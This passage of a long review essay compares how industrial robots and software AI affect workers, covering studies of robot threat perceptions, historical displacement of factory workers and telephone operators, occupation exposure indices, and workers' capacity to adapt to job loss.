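This is the best support so far for Clark's view that a robot with a face feels like a rival. The research on the uncanny valley did little to support that view, but people could like a robot without feeling safe in a job beside it. Waytz (2014) found that people were more comfortable with robots taking jobs that require emotion if the robots seemed to convey more emotion. A hospital that chose an expressive robot to please its patients might therefore make its nurses feel less secure.

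The studies that Wang and colleagues summarise compared robots with other robots, and it is not obvious that a machine needs a body for people to compare themselves with it. Office software now often has a name, a voice and a friendly manner, and it can do the tasks on which office workers compare themselves with one another. A lawyer might find it easier to feel superior to a humanoid that folds towels than to a program that drafts a better contract.

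Believing that robots have minds does not seem to have the same effect as seeing them look human. The participants whom De Freitas and colleagues persuaded that robots could be conscious felt a greater symbolic threat, to human distinctiveness, but not a greater realistic threat, to jobs (6.09 against 6.35, not a reliable difference). These participants were thinking mostly about being served or befriended by robots, whereas the call-centre workers and nurses in the other studies had reason to think about their own jobs.

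A human touch does not always make a robot more welcome. Armstrong and colleagues describe an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio that gave its new robot a name so that machine operators would accept it as a "teammate". Some operators worried that it threatened the core of their job. Others found it useless because it often stopped and they could load and unload parts faster by hand.

People who have worked with robots often have practical complaints like these. Finnish researchers asked employees with experience of physical robots, mostly in Britain and the United States, what they feared about working with them in future, and 326 of 391 described at least one fear. Job loss and changed roles came up 165 times and unreliable machines 94 times. Some respondents expected to spend their days repairing or "babysitting" a robot. Threats to identity, self-worth and skills came up only 31 times, as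 often as the fear that robots would take over. This is roughly what one would expect from Granulo's findings, with economic worries much more common than worries about self-worth.

Only a few respondents said they disliked robots that looked too human. Respondents may have grown used to their robots' appearance, or the robots may not have looked human, as the sample included warehouse, packaging and laboratory robots. Four-fifths of the respondents had a degree, so the survey provides little evidence about the manual workers at the centre of the robot debate. The question was also worded as if respondents had fears to report.

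An office worker could have most of the same fears about software, including job loss, unnoticed mistakes, lost skills and less contact with colleagues. The main exception is physical injury. Respondents mentioned safety 61 times, but that count also includes hacking and loss of privacy. A robot can crush a hand, and a worker who distrusts it has to think about that all day. None of the experiments on job insecurity measured this stress.

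### Effects on how people treat one another

Fear for their jobs may also change how people feel about other groups, and psychologists disagree about whether it makes them more or less prejudiced. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found in 2020 that people who worried more about automation viewed immigrants more negatively. In the same year, Jackson, Castelo and Gray found that drawing people's attention to robot workers reduced their prejudice against other groups. They argued that robots make the differences between humans look small, so people think of themselves as members of one human group.

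Both findings could be true of the same person at different times. People thinking about scarce jobs have a reason to resent every competitor, human or robot, but they may feel closer to other people when they think about how strange robots are. If so, a robot's effect would depend partly on whether people encounter it in news about layoffs or as a curiosity. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the Singapore experiment gives it some indirect support, because the same kind of contrast determined whether people felt insecure.

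Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, report that people who feel threatened by robots become less generous. Their two largest samples came from European opinion surveys of 27,901 and 26,751 people. In the first, people who felt more threatened by robots tended to live in countries that scored lower on an index of giving, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.13. The index also closely follows national income, with a correlation of 0.81, though Xu and colleagues list income and inequality among their controls. Because the index describes countries and not individuals, the comparison cannot show that a worried person gives less than an unworried neighbour.

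Their experiments are more informative. In several of them, videos, news pages or writing tasks that made robots seem more threatening also made people less inclined to help others, and anxiety about the future of humans as a group accounted for part of the drop. In one, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to people in need, and a greater sense of threat reduced the help they gave.

Another experiment, with 400 people, found that the threat reduced generosity towards outsiders but not towards members of the participant's own group. This is close to the opposite of what Jackson, Castelo and Gray found, even though Xu and colleagues credit Jackson's work as the source of the news pages they used. One difference is that Xu and colleagues measured willingness to help rather than prejudice, and people can be less prejudiced against a group without wanting to help it.

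Feng Yu, one of the three researchers, also worked on three experiments about hierarchy, described in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 270 people in China read either an article about robots replacing human workers or one that dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read the threatening article felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred strict social ranks more strongly. According to Yu, people who lose control look for order elsewhere, and a clear hierarchy makes life more predictable. In the second experiment, with 400 people, the threat did not have this effect on those who had just written about a time when they felt in control.

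The third experiment used videos instead of articles. Some of the 458 participants saw robots carry boxes, open doors and hold conversations, and others saw robots fail at the same things. Watching the capable robots increased preference for hierarchy only among participants who had read that society lacked the laws to manage the technology. The videos made no reliable difference among those who had read that good laws were in place. This suggests that people's political reaction to a robot rollout may depend on how well they think their government is handling it.

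Hiebert expects robots to produce a populist revolt, but a preference for strict hierarchy could make workers more obedient to their employers, or more willing to vote for a strong leader. Yu notes that all the participants were Chinese and might accept hierarchy more readily than people in Western countries. Yu also says the experiments may have conflated robots with AI, so some participants who read about machines taking human jobs may have been thinking of software.

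## What did earlier waves of automation do to the workers they displaced?

Most of the people in those experiments only imagined losing a job. Factory robots, automatic telephone exchanges and office computers actually displaced workers, and economists have traced what happened to many of them. No study directly compares workers who lost jobs to robots with workers who lost them to software, so the comparison has to draw on separate episodes, of which industrial robots are the best documented.

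### How automation removes jobs and creates them

Economists often analyse automation task by task. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) models each industry as a list of tasks, some of which robots can do. When robots become able to do more of these tasks, there are two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour that follows when production gets cheaper. For example, if robots weld car bodies, welders lose work. But cheaper cars sell better, so the plant may need more inspectors and drivers, and buyers have money left over to spend in restaurants.

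Which effect is larger depends on how much the robot saves:

saving = 1 − (cost of the task when a robot does it ÷ cost when a worker does it)

If a worker does a task for $10, a robot that does it for $9 saves 10%, and one that does it for $2 saves 80%. The worker loses the task either way, but owners and customers gain one dollar to spend on other things in the first case and eight in the second. In this model, machines harm workers most when they are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, while far cheaper machines can raise employment and wages overall. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed a saving of about 30% in their estimates.

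The model also separates automation from other kinds of investment. If a firm makes its existing welding robots faster, nobody loses a task, because the robots already do the welding. Production becomes cheaper, which helps the remaining workers.

Technology can also create new kinds of work, such as programming robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slow growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

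### One more robot per thousand workers

To find out which force had been stronger, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, covering the whole mainland United States. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so they estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had:

exposure = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × robots the industry added per thousand workers)

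If a fifth of a town's jobs are in car plants, carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry adds any, the town's exposure is two robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted the robots that an industry would have added just by growing. As a check, they looked at where the firms that install and program robots, called integrators, operate and found more of them in the more exposed areas.

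A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed areas could still mislead. A strong union might push up wages and lead carmakers to buy robots, or a recession in Detroit might cut jobs and change how many robots local firms buy. In either case, robot use and employment would be correlated even if robots hadn't caused the change in jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that should affect American jobs only through American robot adoption. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, and their manufacturers had no reason to respond to American labour relations. If the same industries adopted robots in Europe and the United States, the likely reason was that the technology had improved. Acemoglu and Restrepo combined the European figures with each American area's mix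 of industries in 1970, before robots arrived, and used only the part of American adoption that this combination predicted. They left out Germany because it was too far ahead to be a good guide.

The method fails if something else hit the same industries in Europe and America at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates barely changed when they controlled for Chinese competition, the most obvious candidate. They also found that the most exposed areas were not falling behind from 1970 to 1990, so the robots did not simply go to places already in decline.

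Between 1993 and 2007 American industry added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with areas that added none. Their national estimates are smaller, 0.2 points and 0.42%, because people everywhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. The national figures depend on assumptions about trade between areas, and they advise more caution with them. Summaries still quote the ranges from their 2017 draft, 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

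In a town of 100,000 workers, one more robot per thousand workers means 100 more robots. At the paper's ratio of workers to population, the town would have about 167,000 people of working age. It would lose jobs equal to 0.39% of that number, which is about 650 jobs, or roughly six per robot. A worker who earned $40,000 a year would earn about $310 less. Gains in other places would reduce the loss for the whole country to about 330 jobs.

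Manufacturing would account for a little over a third of the 650 lost local jobs, or perhaps 230. The other 420 or so would be in building firms, shops and personal services, because families with less factory income spend less. A hairdresser who loses her customers this way may have had no contact with robots and has little reason to blame them. About three-quarters of the people left without work, or nearly 500, would leave the labour force, and the rest would keep looking for a job.

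The losses fell most heavily on assemblers, machinists, welders and people who move materials. Employment fell more among men (0.57 percentage points) than among women (0.34), and wages fell mainly in the lower and middle part of the pay scale. Even people with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo.

These are serious losses for a town, but the national total was modest, at about 400,000 jobs by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate. They calculate that competition from Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

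The estimate also relies heavily on one industry. Carmaking explains 67% of the differences in exposure to robots between areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they analyzed carmaking and other industries separately. But if something else was hurting car towns, the estimate could include that harm too.

### Why other studies find smaller losses, or none

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and did not significantly reduce total hours of work, but did reduce the share of work done by low-skilled people. This conflicts with the American result less than it seems to, because a comparison between industries leaves out the hairdresser, whose job is in a different industry from the robots, while a comparison between towns includes her but leaves out the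 benefits that spread to the rest of the country.

Results from studies of individual firms are even more favourable. In France and Spain, firms that bought robots grew and took on workers. But much of their growth came at the expense of competitors without robots, according to the research review in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026), so their hiring doesn't show that robots create jobs overall. *Robots and Non-Participation* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2026) likewise concludes that in Europe the job losses occurred at firms that did not adopt robots and became less competitive.

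Workers can be displaced by automation without recognizing the cause. When a furniture factory closes because a rival has automated, its workers lose their jobs to robots in another town, but to them the closure looks like the result of bad management or unfair competition.

Institutions also seem to matter. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that German manufacturing lost jobs to robots but that new service jobs made up for the losses. Workers already at the plants mostly kept their jobs, often by taking on new tasks for the same employer. Young people were affected most, because fewer factory jobs were open to them, and many chose university over vocational training. German firms and works councils have long preferred retraining staff to dismissing them, which may explain why German factory workers were safer from displacement than American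 ones.

Studies elsewhere in Europe found results similar to Germany's. *Robots and employment* (2020), a study of Italy up to 2016, found no harm to total employment. Its estimate for manufacturing jobs was negative, but became weak or disappeared when the study accounted for trade and computer technology, and people already working in factories did not lose out on average. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) found that robots raised employment across European countries, mainly because fewer workers left or lost their jobs. The effects were strongest where labour costs were low or average, perhaps because robots helped firms there to expand.

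In the United States, the estimated effect of robots on jobs changed over time. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found that from 2005 to 2016 robots first reduced local employment and later increased it. ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16* (2023), a summary from a Washington think tank, puts the later gain at 13 to 16 jobs per robot and treats it as a sign that robots do not reduce employment overall. Altindag and colleagues, using Acemoglu and Restrepo's method, also found that robots were associated with job losses early in the 2004–2016 period, little change around 2010, and gains afterwards.

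The reversal may have happened because firms and workers adapted, or it may have more to do with the car industry than with robots. Chung and Lee found that the car industry drove most of it, and Altindag and colleagues report that carmakers bought 81% of the new industrial robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016. The American car industry nearly collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so towns with many robots would have lost jobs and regained them even if robots had no effect. Altindag and colleagues calculate that their data on 19 industries contain only about as much independent information as data on two would. One robot could not plausibly create 13 to 16 jobs, and the car industry's recovery probably accounts for much of that gain.

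The same weakness affects the earlier, negative estimates, though less severely. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar losses in the 1990s, when the car industry dominated robot adoption less, and also when they excluded carmaking. The most reasonable reading is that robots reduced employment in American factory towns in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that nobody has shown convincingly how they affected it after that.

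### What became of the workers

Di Giacomo and Lerch estimate that each robot added in the United States between 1993 and 2014 pushed four workers out of the labour force, meaning that they neither worked nor looked for work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures imply a similar number, between four and five. An earlier working paper by Lerch estimated two, which suggests how much such estimates vary with the method.

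What people did next depended on their age. Young people stayed in education longer, which may have left them better off. Older workers retired early, and many middle-aged workers went onto disability insurance, the federal programme for people too ill or injured to work. Few who enter it ever return to a job. Di Giacomo and Lerch found that less educated workers suffered most and that the older ones left work for good.

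Altindag and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about disability. Using confidential government records for 557 areas, they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced applications for disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age people between 2004 and 2016. In the town of 100,000 workers, that would be about 13 fewer applications a year. Applications fell most steeply among people aged 55 to 64, the group described as leaving work in the other research, and the share of that group with jobs rose by about 0.28 percentage points.

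The two studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Altindag and colleagues counted everyone who applied for disability insurance, successful or not, while Di Giacomo and Lerch looked at where people went when they stopped working. Total applications can fall while some displaced workers still end up on disability insurance. The periods also differ. Altindag and colleagues found a fall in applications only when the period ran to 2015 or later, by which time employment in robot-heavy areas was growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose main results stop in 2007, found that use of disability and retirement benefits rose with exposure to robots.

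Robots may also have kept some people in work by taking over tasks that injured them. Altindag and colleagues cite research showing fewer workplace injuries in the United States and Germany after firms adopted robots, and fewer accidents, including fatal ones, in Italy. But in Norwegian manufacturing, robots were associated with more sick leave, mainly for muscle and joint problems among manual workers, and with injuries among the technicians who maintained the machines. *Death by Robots?*, by O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, found that drug overdose deaths in the United States increased more in areas that adopted more robots. Robots can evidently prevent injuries to some workers while putting others out of work, and local averages combine both effects.

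The longest-running evidence on people who lose a job they have held for years covers layoffs in general. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms in the 1980s. Their pay began to fall before they left, and years later they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. The losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and rather more with the state of the local economy. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that losing a steady job in a mass layoff cost American men the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over their careers if unemployment was low at the time, and 2.8 years if it was high.

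Most of those people did not lose their jobs to robots. Pennsylvania's steelworkers, for example, faced recession and foreign competition. But they lost seniority and skills that were worth little to another employer, and a long-serving welder whom a firm dismisses outright and replaces with a robot loses the same things. The layoff studies are therefore a fair guide to what happens to such a welder.

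Many firms automate without mass layoffs. *Automatic Reaction*, by James Bessen and colleagues, followed Dutch workers whose employers made large investments in automation, including software as well as machinery. Over the next five years these workers lost, on average, a total of about a tenth of one year's earnings, mostly because some of them left and spent time without work. Older workers lost more. The losses came gradually and affected far fewer people than a mass layoff does. In Germany, *Training or Retiring?* (Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues, 2025) found that robots led to both more training and more early retirement among factory workers in local labour markets.

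### Displacement without a visible rival

Telephone operators once connected calls by hand, plugging cords into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. The switches were physical machines but not robots in the sense used here. Callers dialled the number themselves, and equipment that few people ever saw made the connection.

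*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dial telephones in different years. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared soon after a city switched. Yet the young women who came of age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial work and jobs in places such as restaurants grew enough to absorb them. This illustrates the productivity and reinstatement effects. The women who were already operators did much worse, and ten years later they were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

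In German factories, incumbent workers kept their jobs and newcomers lost out, whereas in American telephone exchanges the incumbents lost out and newcomers found other work. Speed probably explains part of the difference. A car plant can add robots over many years and move its welders to other tasks, but a city switched to dialling more or less at once, which left most of its operators with nothing to do. The employer's choices also mattered. The visibility of the machine doesn't help explain who was harmed in either case.

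Office computers are the nearest historical equivalent of software AI. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and routine calculation, and make people more productive at solving problems and dealing with others. Over the following decades, clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale became scarcer while employment grew at the top and the bottom. Autor and Dorn (2013) found that low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning, catering and caring for others, grew more in American areas that had specialised in routine work, which suggests that some displaced workers moved into those jobs.

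A bookkeeper who ends up serving lunches has lost a lot. But clerical jobs disappeared over decades, and offices could often cut them by not replacing people who left. The losses were also spread nearly everywhere, because every town has offices, so no city was hit as hard by them as Detroit was by the loss of factory jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the effects of robots and computers in the same data, which is rare. They measured each area's exposure to investment in information technology as they had for robots. Employment did not fall in areas with more of this investment, and wages rose slightly. They take this as support for their theory that automation harms workers and other kinds of investment do not. But it is a weak test of what computers did to clerks, because a comparison between areas would not show clerical job losses that happened at about the same rate everywhere. Investment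 in computers also includes both software that replaces people and software that helps them.

The disability records point the same way, with similar limits. Altindag and colleagues repeated their study using the share of local jobs that are routine, a common measure of how easily computers or other machines could do an area's work. Disability claims fell more where routine jobs were common, and the fall was larger among women than men. Areas with many automatable jobs did not see a surge of people leaving work through the disability programme, at least in these years, whatever kind of machine was involved.

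### Did robots do more harm per displaced worker?

Robots probably did more harm to whole towns than office computers did, because industry concentrated them in a few places. Between 1993 and 2007, Detroit's exposure to robots exceeded that of West Palm Beach, Florida, by about nine robots per thousand workers. When a large employer in a place like Detroit lays off workers, they compete for the same few vacancies while local shops are also cutting back. Jacobson and colleagues found larger losses in weak local economies, so a welder dismissed in Michigan would have lost more than an equally skilled bookkeeper dismissed the same day in Chicago.

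The evidence on individual workers is thinner. Factory workers had often been in their jobs for a long time and earned well above what other employers would pay someone with their education, and both tend to make losing a job more costly. Telephone operators were mostly young and new to the job, yet those employed when automation came were still worse off a decade later. Length of service, the local economy and the speed of the change account for most of the harm in these studies, and any of them could make losing a job to software just as bad. A town that depends on call centres could suffer as a car town did if its employers all replaced their staff with software in the same year.

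This partly supports the options premise. Industrial robots did hurt people with few good alternatives, but largely because the buyers were carmakers and metalworking firms. Robots that drive, clean or stock shelves would go to different places and displace different people, and identifying those people requires looking at today's jobs more than at the past.

The history may also be a poor guide to software. Schaal (2025) warns in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that estimates based on robots may not apply to AI, because many workplaces can use the same program at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that some people moved away from the areas that robots hit hardest, although migration was only about a quarter as large as the loss of jobs. Moving could help them because other areas had been spared, but if software displaced the same occupation in every city within a few years,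 its workers would have nowhere better to go.

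## Would robots displace people with fewer options than software does?

Car workers and telephone operators show what happened to people whom machines displaced. To judge who might be next, and how badly off they would be, economists need to measure each occupation's exposure to automation and its workers' adaptive capacity. Researchers have measured exposure many times, mostly for software, but have only recently begun to measure adaptive capacity.

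### Scoring one job twice

Most exposure indices start from O\*NET, a United States government database that lists each occupation's tasks and abilities. In a task-based index, people or an AI model judge whether a technology could do each task, and the occupation's score is the share of its work that the technology could do. A welder's job gets very different scores for robots and software.

Suppose, for illustration, that a welder's 40-hour week consists of 20 hours joining metal, 8 hours moving parts and climbing to reach the joints, 6 hours checking finished welds, 4 hours reading drawings and planning, and 2 hours on records and messages. A robot with a camera can do the joining, so at least half the job is exposed. Whether the moving and climbing also count as exposed depends on the workplace. Anthropic distinguished between tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them,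 such as assembly lines; tasks they can do in fairly orderly places, such as warehouses; and tasks they can do somewhere as unpredictable as a public road. In a factory bay, a robot could also move the parts, which raises the exposure to 28 hours, or 70%. On a half-finished bridge, it might do none of the moving or climbing.

Many researchers measure a job's exposure to software AI with the scoring method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024). A task counts in full if a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. The welder's two hours of records and messages count in full and the four hours of drawings and planning count as two, so the job is 10% exposed.

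Neither score means that the welder will be out of work, because a workshop that buys the robot still needs people for the tasks around the welding. Shifting large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality would cost about five times as much with automation as with a person, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on Anthropic's study. The workshop might keep five of its ten welders, or all ten if it wins more orders.

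Sartor and colleagues scored abilities instead of tasks. From 78 documents on robotics they drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground. They then had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and added them up for each ability, so that an ability's relatedness to robotics can range from 0 to 16. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of these totals:

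exposure = sum over abilities of (relatedness × importance × level) ÷ sum over abilities of (importance × level)

Importance is how much an ability matters in an occupation, and level is how much of it the occupation demands. Spatial orientation has the highest relatedness, at 11.75, and written expression the lowest, at 0.31. The high score for spatial orientation probably explains why airline pilots rank so high, since flying depends on judging position and distance. Sartor and colleagues deliberately ignored cost, regulation and whether today's robots are good enough, and they describe their index as an upper bound. Hand sewers rank third, although limp cloth is hard for robots to handle.

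### Who is exposed to which machine

Both robot studies from autumn 2026 found that robots threaten a different group of workers than software does. Anthropic found that the workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. Drivers and warehouse workers scored high on exposure, and packers scored 97%, the highest of the examples in the Korean report. Nurses and general repair workers scored low because today's robots can do little of their work, even under tightly controlled conditions.

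Sartor and colleagues found the same pattern, but more strongly for education than for pay. Exposure had a correlation of −0.71 with required education, −0.55 with the share of women in the occupation and −0.42 with pay, where −1 would mean that exposure always falls as the other measure rises. Many exposed jobs, such as operating a crane, pay fairly well for people without a degree. Those workers may have fewer options than their wages suggest, because few other employers would pay them as much.

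Sartor and colleagues ranked 22 broad groups of occupations by exposure to robots and by exposure to language models, and one ranking was almost the reverse of the other (a correlation of −0.93). Each score below is the number of standard deviations a group is above or below the average occupation.

| Occupations | Workers (millions) | Robots | Software AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 | −1.33 |
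| Transport and moving materials | 9.2 | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 7.6 | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 7.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Management | 10.5 | −0.92 | 1.01 |
| Legal | 1.3 | −1.43 | 1.39 |

Robots also threaten jobs in different places than software does. About 23% of workers in Indiana and 24% in Kentucky are in industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 12% in New York State and 7% in Washington, D.C. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries highly exposed to software AI. The national figures are 18% for robots and 43% for software, so software could reach more than twice as many people. But because every state has drivers and builders, robots that drive, pack and build would be spread more widely than the welding arms of the 1990s, which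 were concentrated around Detroit.

An older study, Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), reached a similar result by comparing the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks. Robot patents overlapped most with low-paid work, patents for older kinds of software with work in the middle of the pay scale, and AI patents with highly paid work. Webb's robots were mostly machines programmed for repetitive factory tasks. The newer studies cover far more versatile robots, but still associate them with work towards the bottom of the pay scale.

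Exposure to software does not always lead to replacement, however, which weakens the contrast. Using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, the American research group Equitable Growth found that well-paid occupations were more exposed to uses in which the AI helps a person do a task, and lower-paid occupations to uses in which it does the task itself. If firms follow the same pattern when they cut staff, the people who lose work to software will be poorer than those who are only exposed to it.

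### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines often do well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy, a pattern researchers now call Moravec's paradox. A program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, but building a robot that can tidy an unfamiliar bedroom is still difficult.

Schaal used the paradox to build an exposure index that is meant to stay valid as AI improves. A common evolutionary explanation of the paradox is that people have been seeing, grasping and balancing for far longer than they have been doing mathematics, so almost everyone is very good at the older skills and a machine has a high standard to match. Skills that evolved late vary more from person to person. Schaal therefore had AI models score about 19,000 tasks for how much people's performance varies. The models also scored how much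 digital training data there is, how much tacit knowledge a task needs (know-how that people can't easily put into words), and how much better suited the human brain is to the task than an artificial neural network.

Schaal's index ranks management, science and technical occupations as the most exposed and maintenance, farming and construction as the least, whereas Sartor's puts construction at the top. These results are compatible because Sartor and colleagues ask which jobs robots would affect if robotics delivered what its developers hope for, while Schaal asks which jobs are easiest to automate. Together, they suggest that capable robots would affect physical workers the most but may take the longest to reach them.

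The paradox is a tendency, though, and engineers have been weakening it. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. In addition, AI models produced Schaal's scores by judging written descriptions of tasks. The scores agree fairly well with those of Eloundou and colleagues (correlation 0.72), but that may partly be because both teams used AI models as judges.

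### Who could recover from losing a job

Exposure shows only whose work might change. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering almost all American workers, for how well the people in them could get through losing a job. They combined four measures:

- savings that people can easily spend, leaving out homes, cars and businesses and subtracting unsecured debts;
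- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other jobs, with more weight on large and growing occupations;
- how dense the job markets are where its workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

All four measures count equally, and the result is a percentile, so a score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers. Some evidence supports each measure. For example, in one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, people aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find new ones than those aged 35 to 44.

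Occupations more exposed to software AI tended to have higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of about 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average scores. Marketing managers and web designers scored close to 100. This indirectly supports the premise that robots would displace people with fewer options. If people exposed to software are better able to adapt than average, and people exposed to robots mostly have the opposite kinds of job, robots should displace people who are less able to adapt. Manning and Aguirre did not test the part about robots, and it has clear exceptions. Electricians, for example, are in the group most exposed to robots in Sartor's ranking but have high adaptive capacity.

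Desk workers' advantage also comes largely from money and location. Exposure to software correlated at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with dense job markets, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings help people wait for a suitable job, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that they lead to better pay in the next one. Studies of education disagree. One they cite found that graduates who lost their jobs took a 20% wage cut, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school, while another found smaller losses among the better educated. A lawyer may therefore lose a larger share of pay than a packer and still be better off.

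### The clerical workers

American office clerks are the main counterexample to the idea that robots would displace people with fewer options than software does. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings Institution summary, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found 6.1 million people in occupations in the top quarter for exposure to software and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Of these people, 86% are women. About five million work in three occupations: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000). The secretaries and administrative assistants scored 14 out of 100 for adaptive capacity.

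These workers have small savings and narrow skills, and many are nearing retirement, so they resemble the displaced factory workers of the 1990s more than the professionals people usually picture losing office jobs to AI. There are about as many of them as there are construction workers. Software therefore threatens vulnerable workers as well as comfortable ones.

They are also spread thinly, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers in nine out of ten American towns and cities. The highest shares are in state capitals and university towns such as Laramie, Wyoming. Displacing them would therefore do less harm to any one town, but politicians could overlook it more easily. Mark Muro, who worked on the Brookings summary, told CBS News that such occupations "have been under attack for a long time" from information technology. Software that can handle a whole office's correspondence might remove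 the remaining jobs faster than office computers removed the earlier ones.

The index measures how easily people find new work and what they then earn. It does not cover the loss of identity or purpose, so it cannot show whether losing a job after 30 years would hurt a secretary more than a truck driver. It also describes occupations rather than individuals, though a young clerk in Chicago has better prospects than an older one in Laramie.

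### What software AI has done to jobs so far

By late 2026, the evidence that software AI displaces workers was strongest for the young. Schaal reviews two studies from 2025. In one, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, mainly where AI does the work rather than assisting with it. In the other, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that firms adopting AI had cut their hiring of junior staff by 22% from 2023.

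Both studies fit the idea that AI can already do what beginners do, such as drafting and basic coding, but lacks the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. Schaal found that tacit knowledge is more common in better-paid work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI help raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among the least experienced. This result seems to contradict the idea but also fits it, because a company whose novices can each do more can handle the same number of calls with fewer of them.

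Young people may instead have been unlucky in their timing. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and these firms were both early users of AI and quick to stop recruiting. The 13% is also a comparison with other workers, so it includes any growth in less exposed jobs. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers found only "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring of young people in exposed jobs, CBS News reported, and thought that early fears about graduate unemployment might be overblown. Their usage data also make it harder to blame AI for everything since 2023. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but recorded use of Claude covered only 33% even in 2026.

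More recently, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior technical staff had come to make up a smaller share of the company's recruits, and managers now valued independence and judgment more than technical expertise. This evidence comes closer to showing the cause than a national comparison does, because the researchers could see what the agents were doing. But it covers only one unusual company, which sells the agents, and a smaller share of junior recruits doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them.

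The clearest losses are among freelancers, who have no employer to protect them. After ChatGPT was released, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the platform Upwork received 2% fewer orders and earned 5% less, according to research that Schaal summarises. Marciniak reports that a strong record did not protect freelancers. These losses are modest, but they date from when the programs were much weaker than they are now.

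A young person who never gets a first job does not count as displaced, since there was no job to lose. Manning and Aguirre's main index also treats youth only as an advantage. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, because people who start work during a recession can earn less for years, and small early gaps add up. If AI mainly keeps people from starting office careers, a measure of how well existing workers can recover will miss much of the harm.

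### If the desk jobs go first

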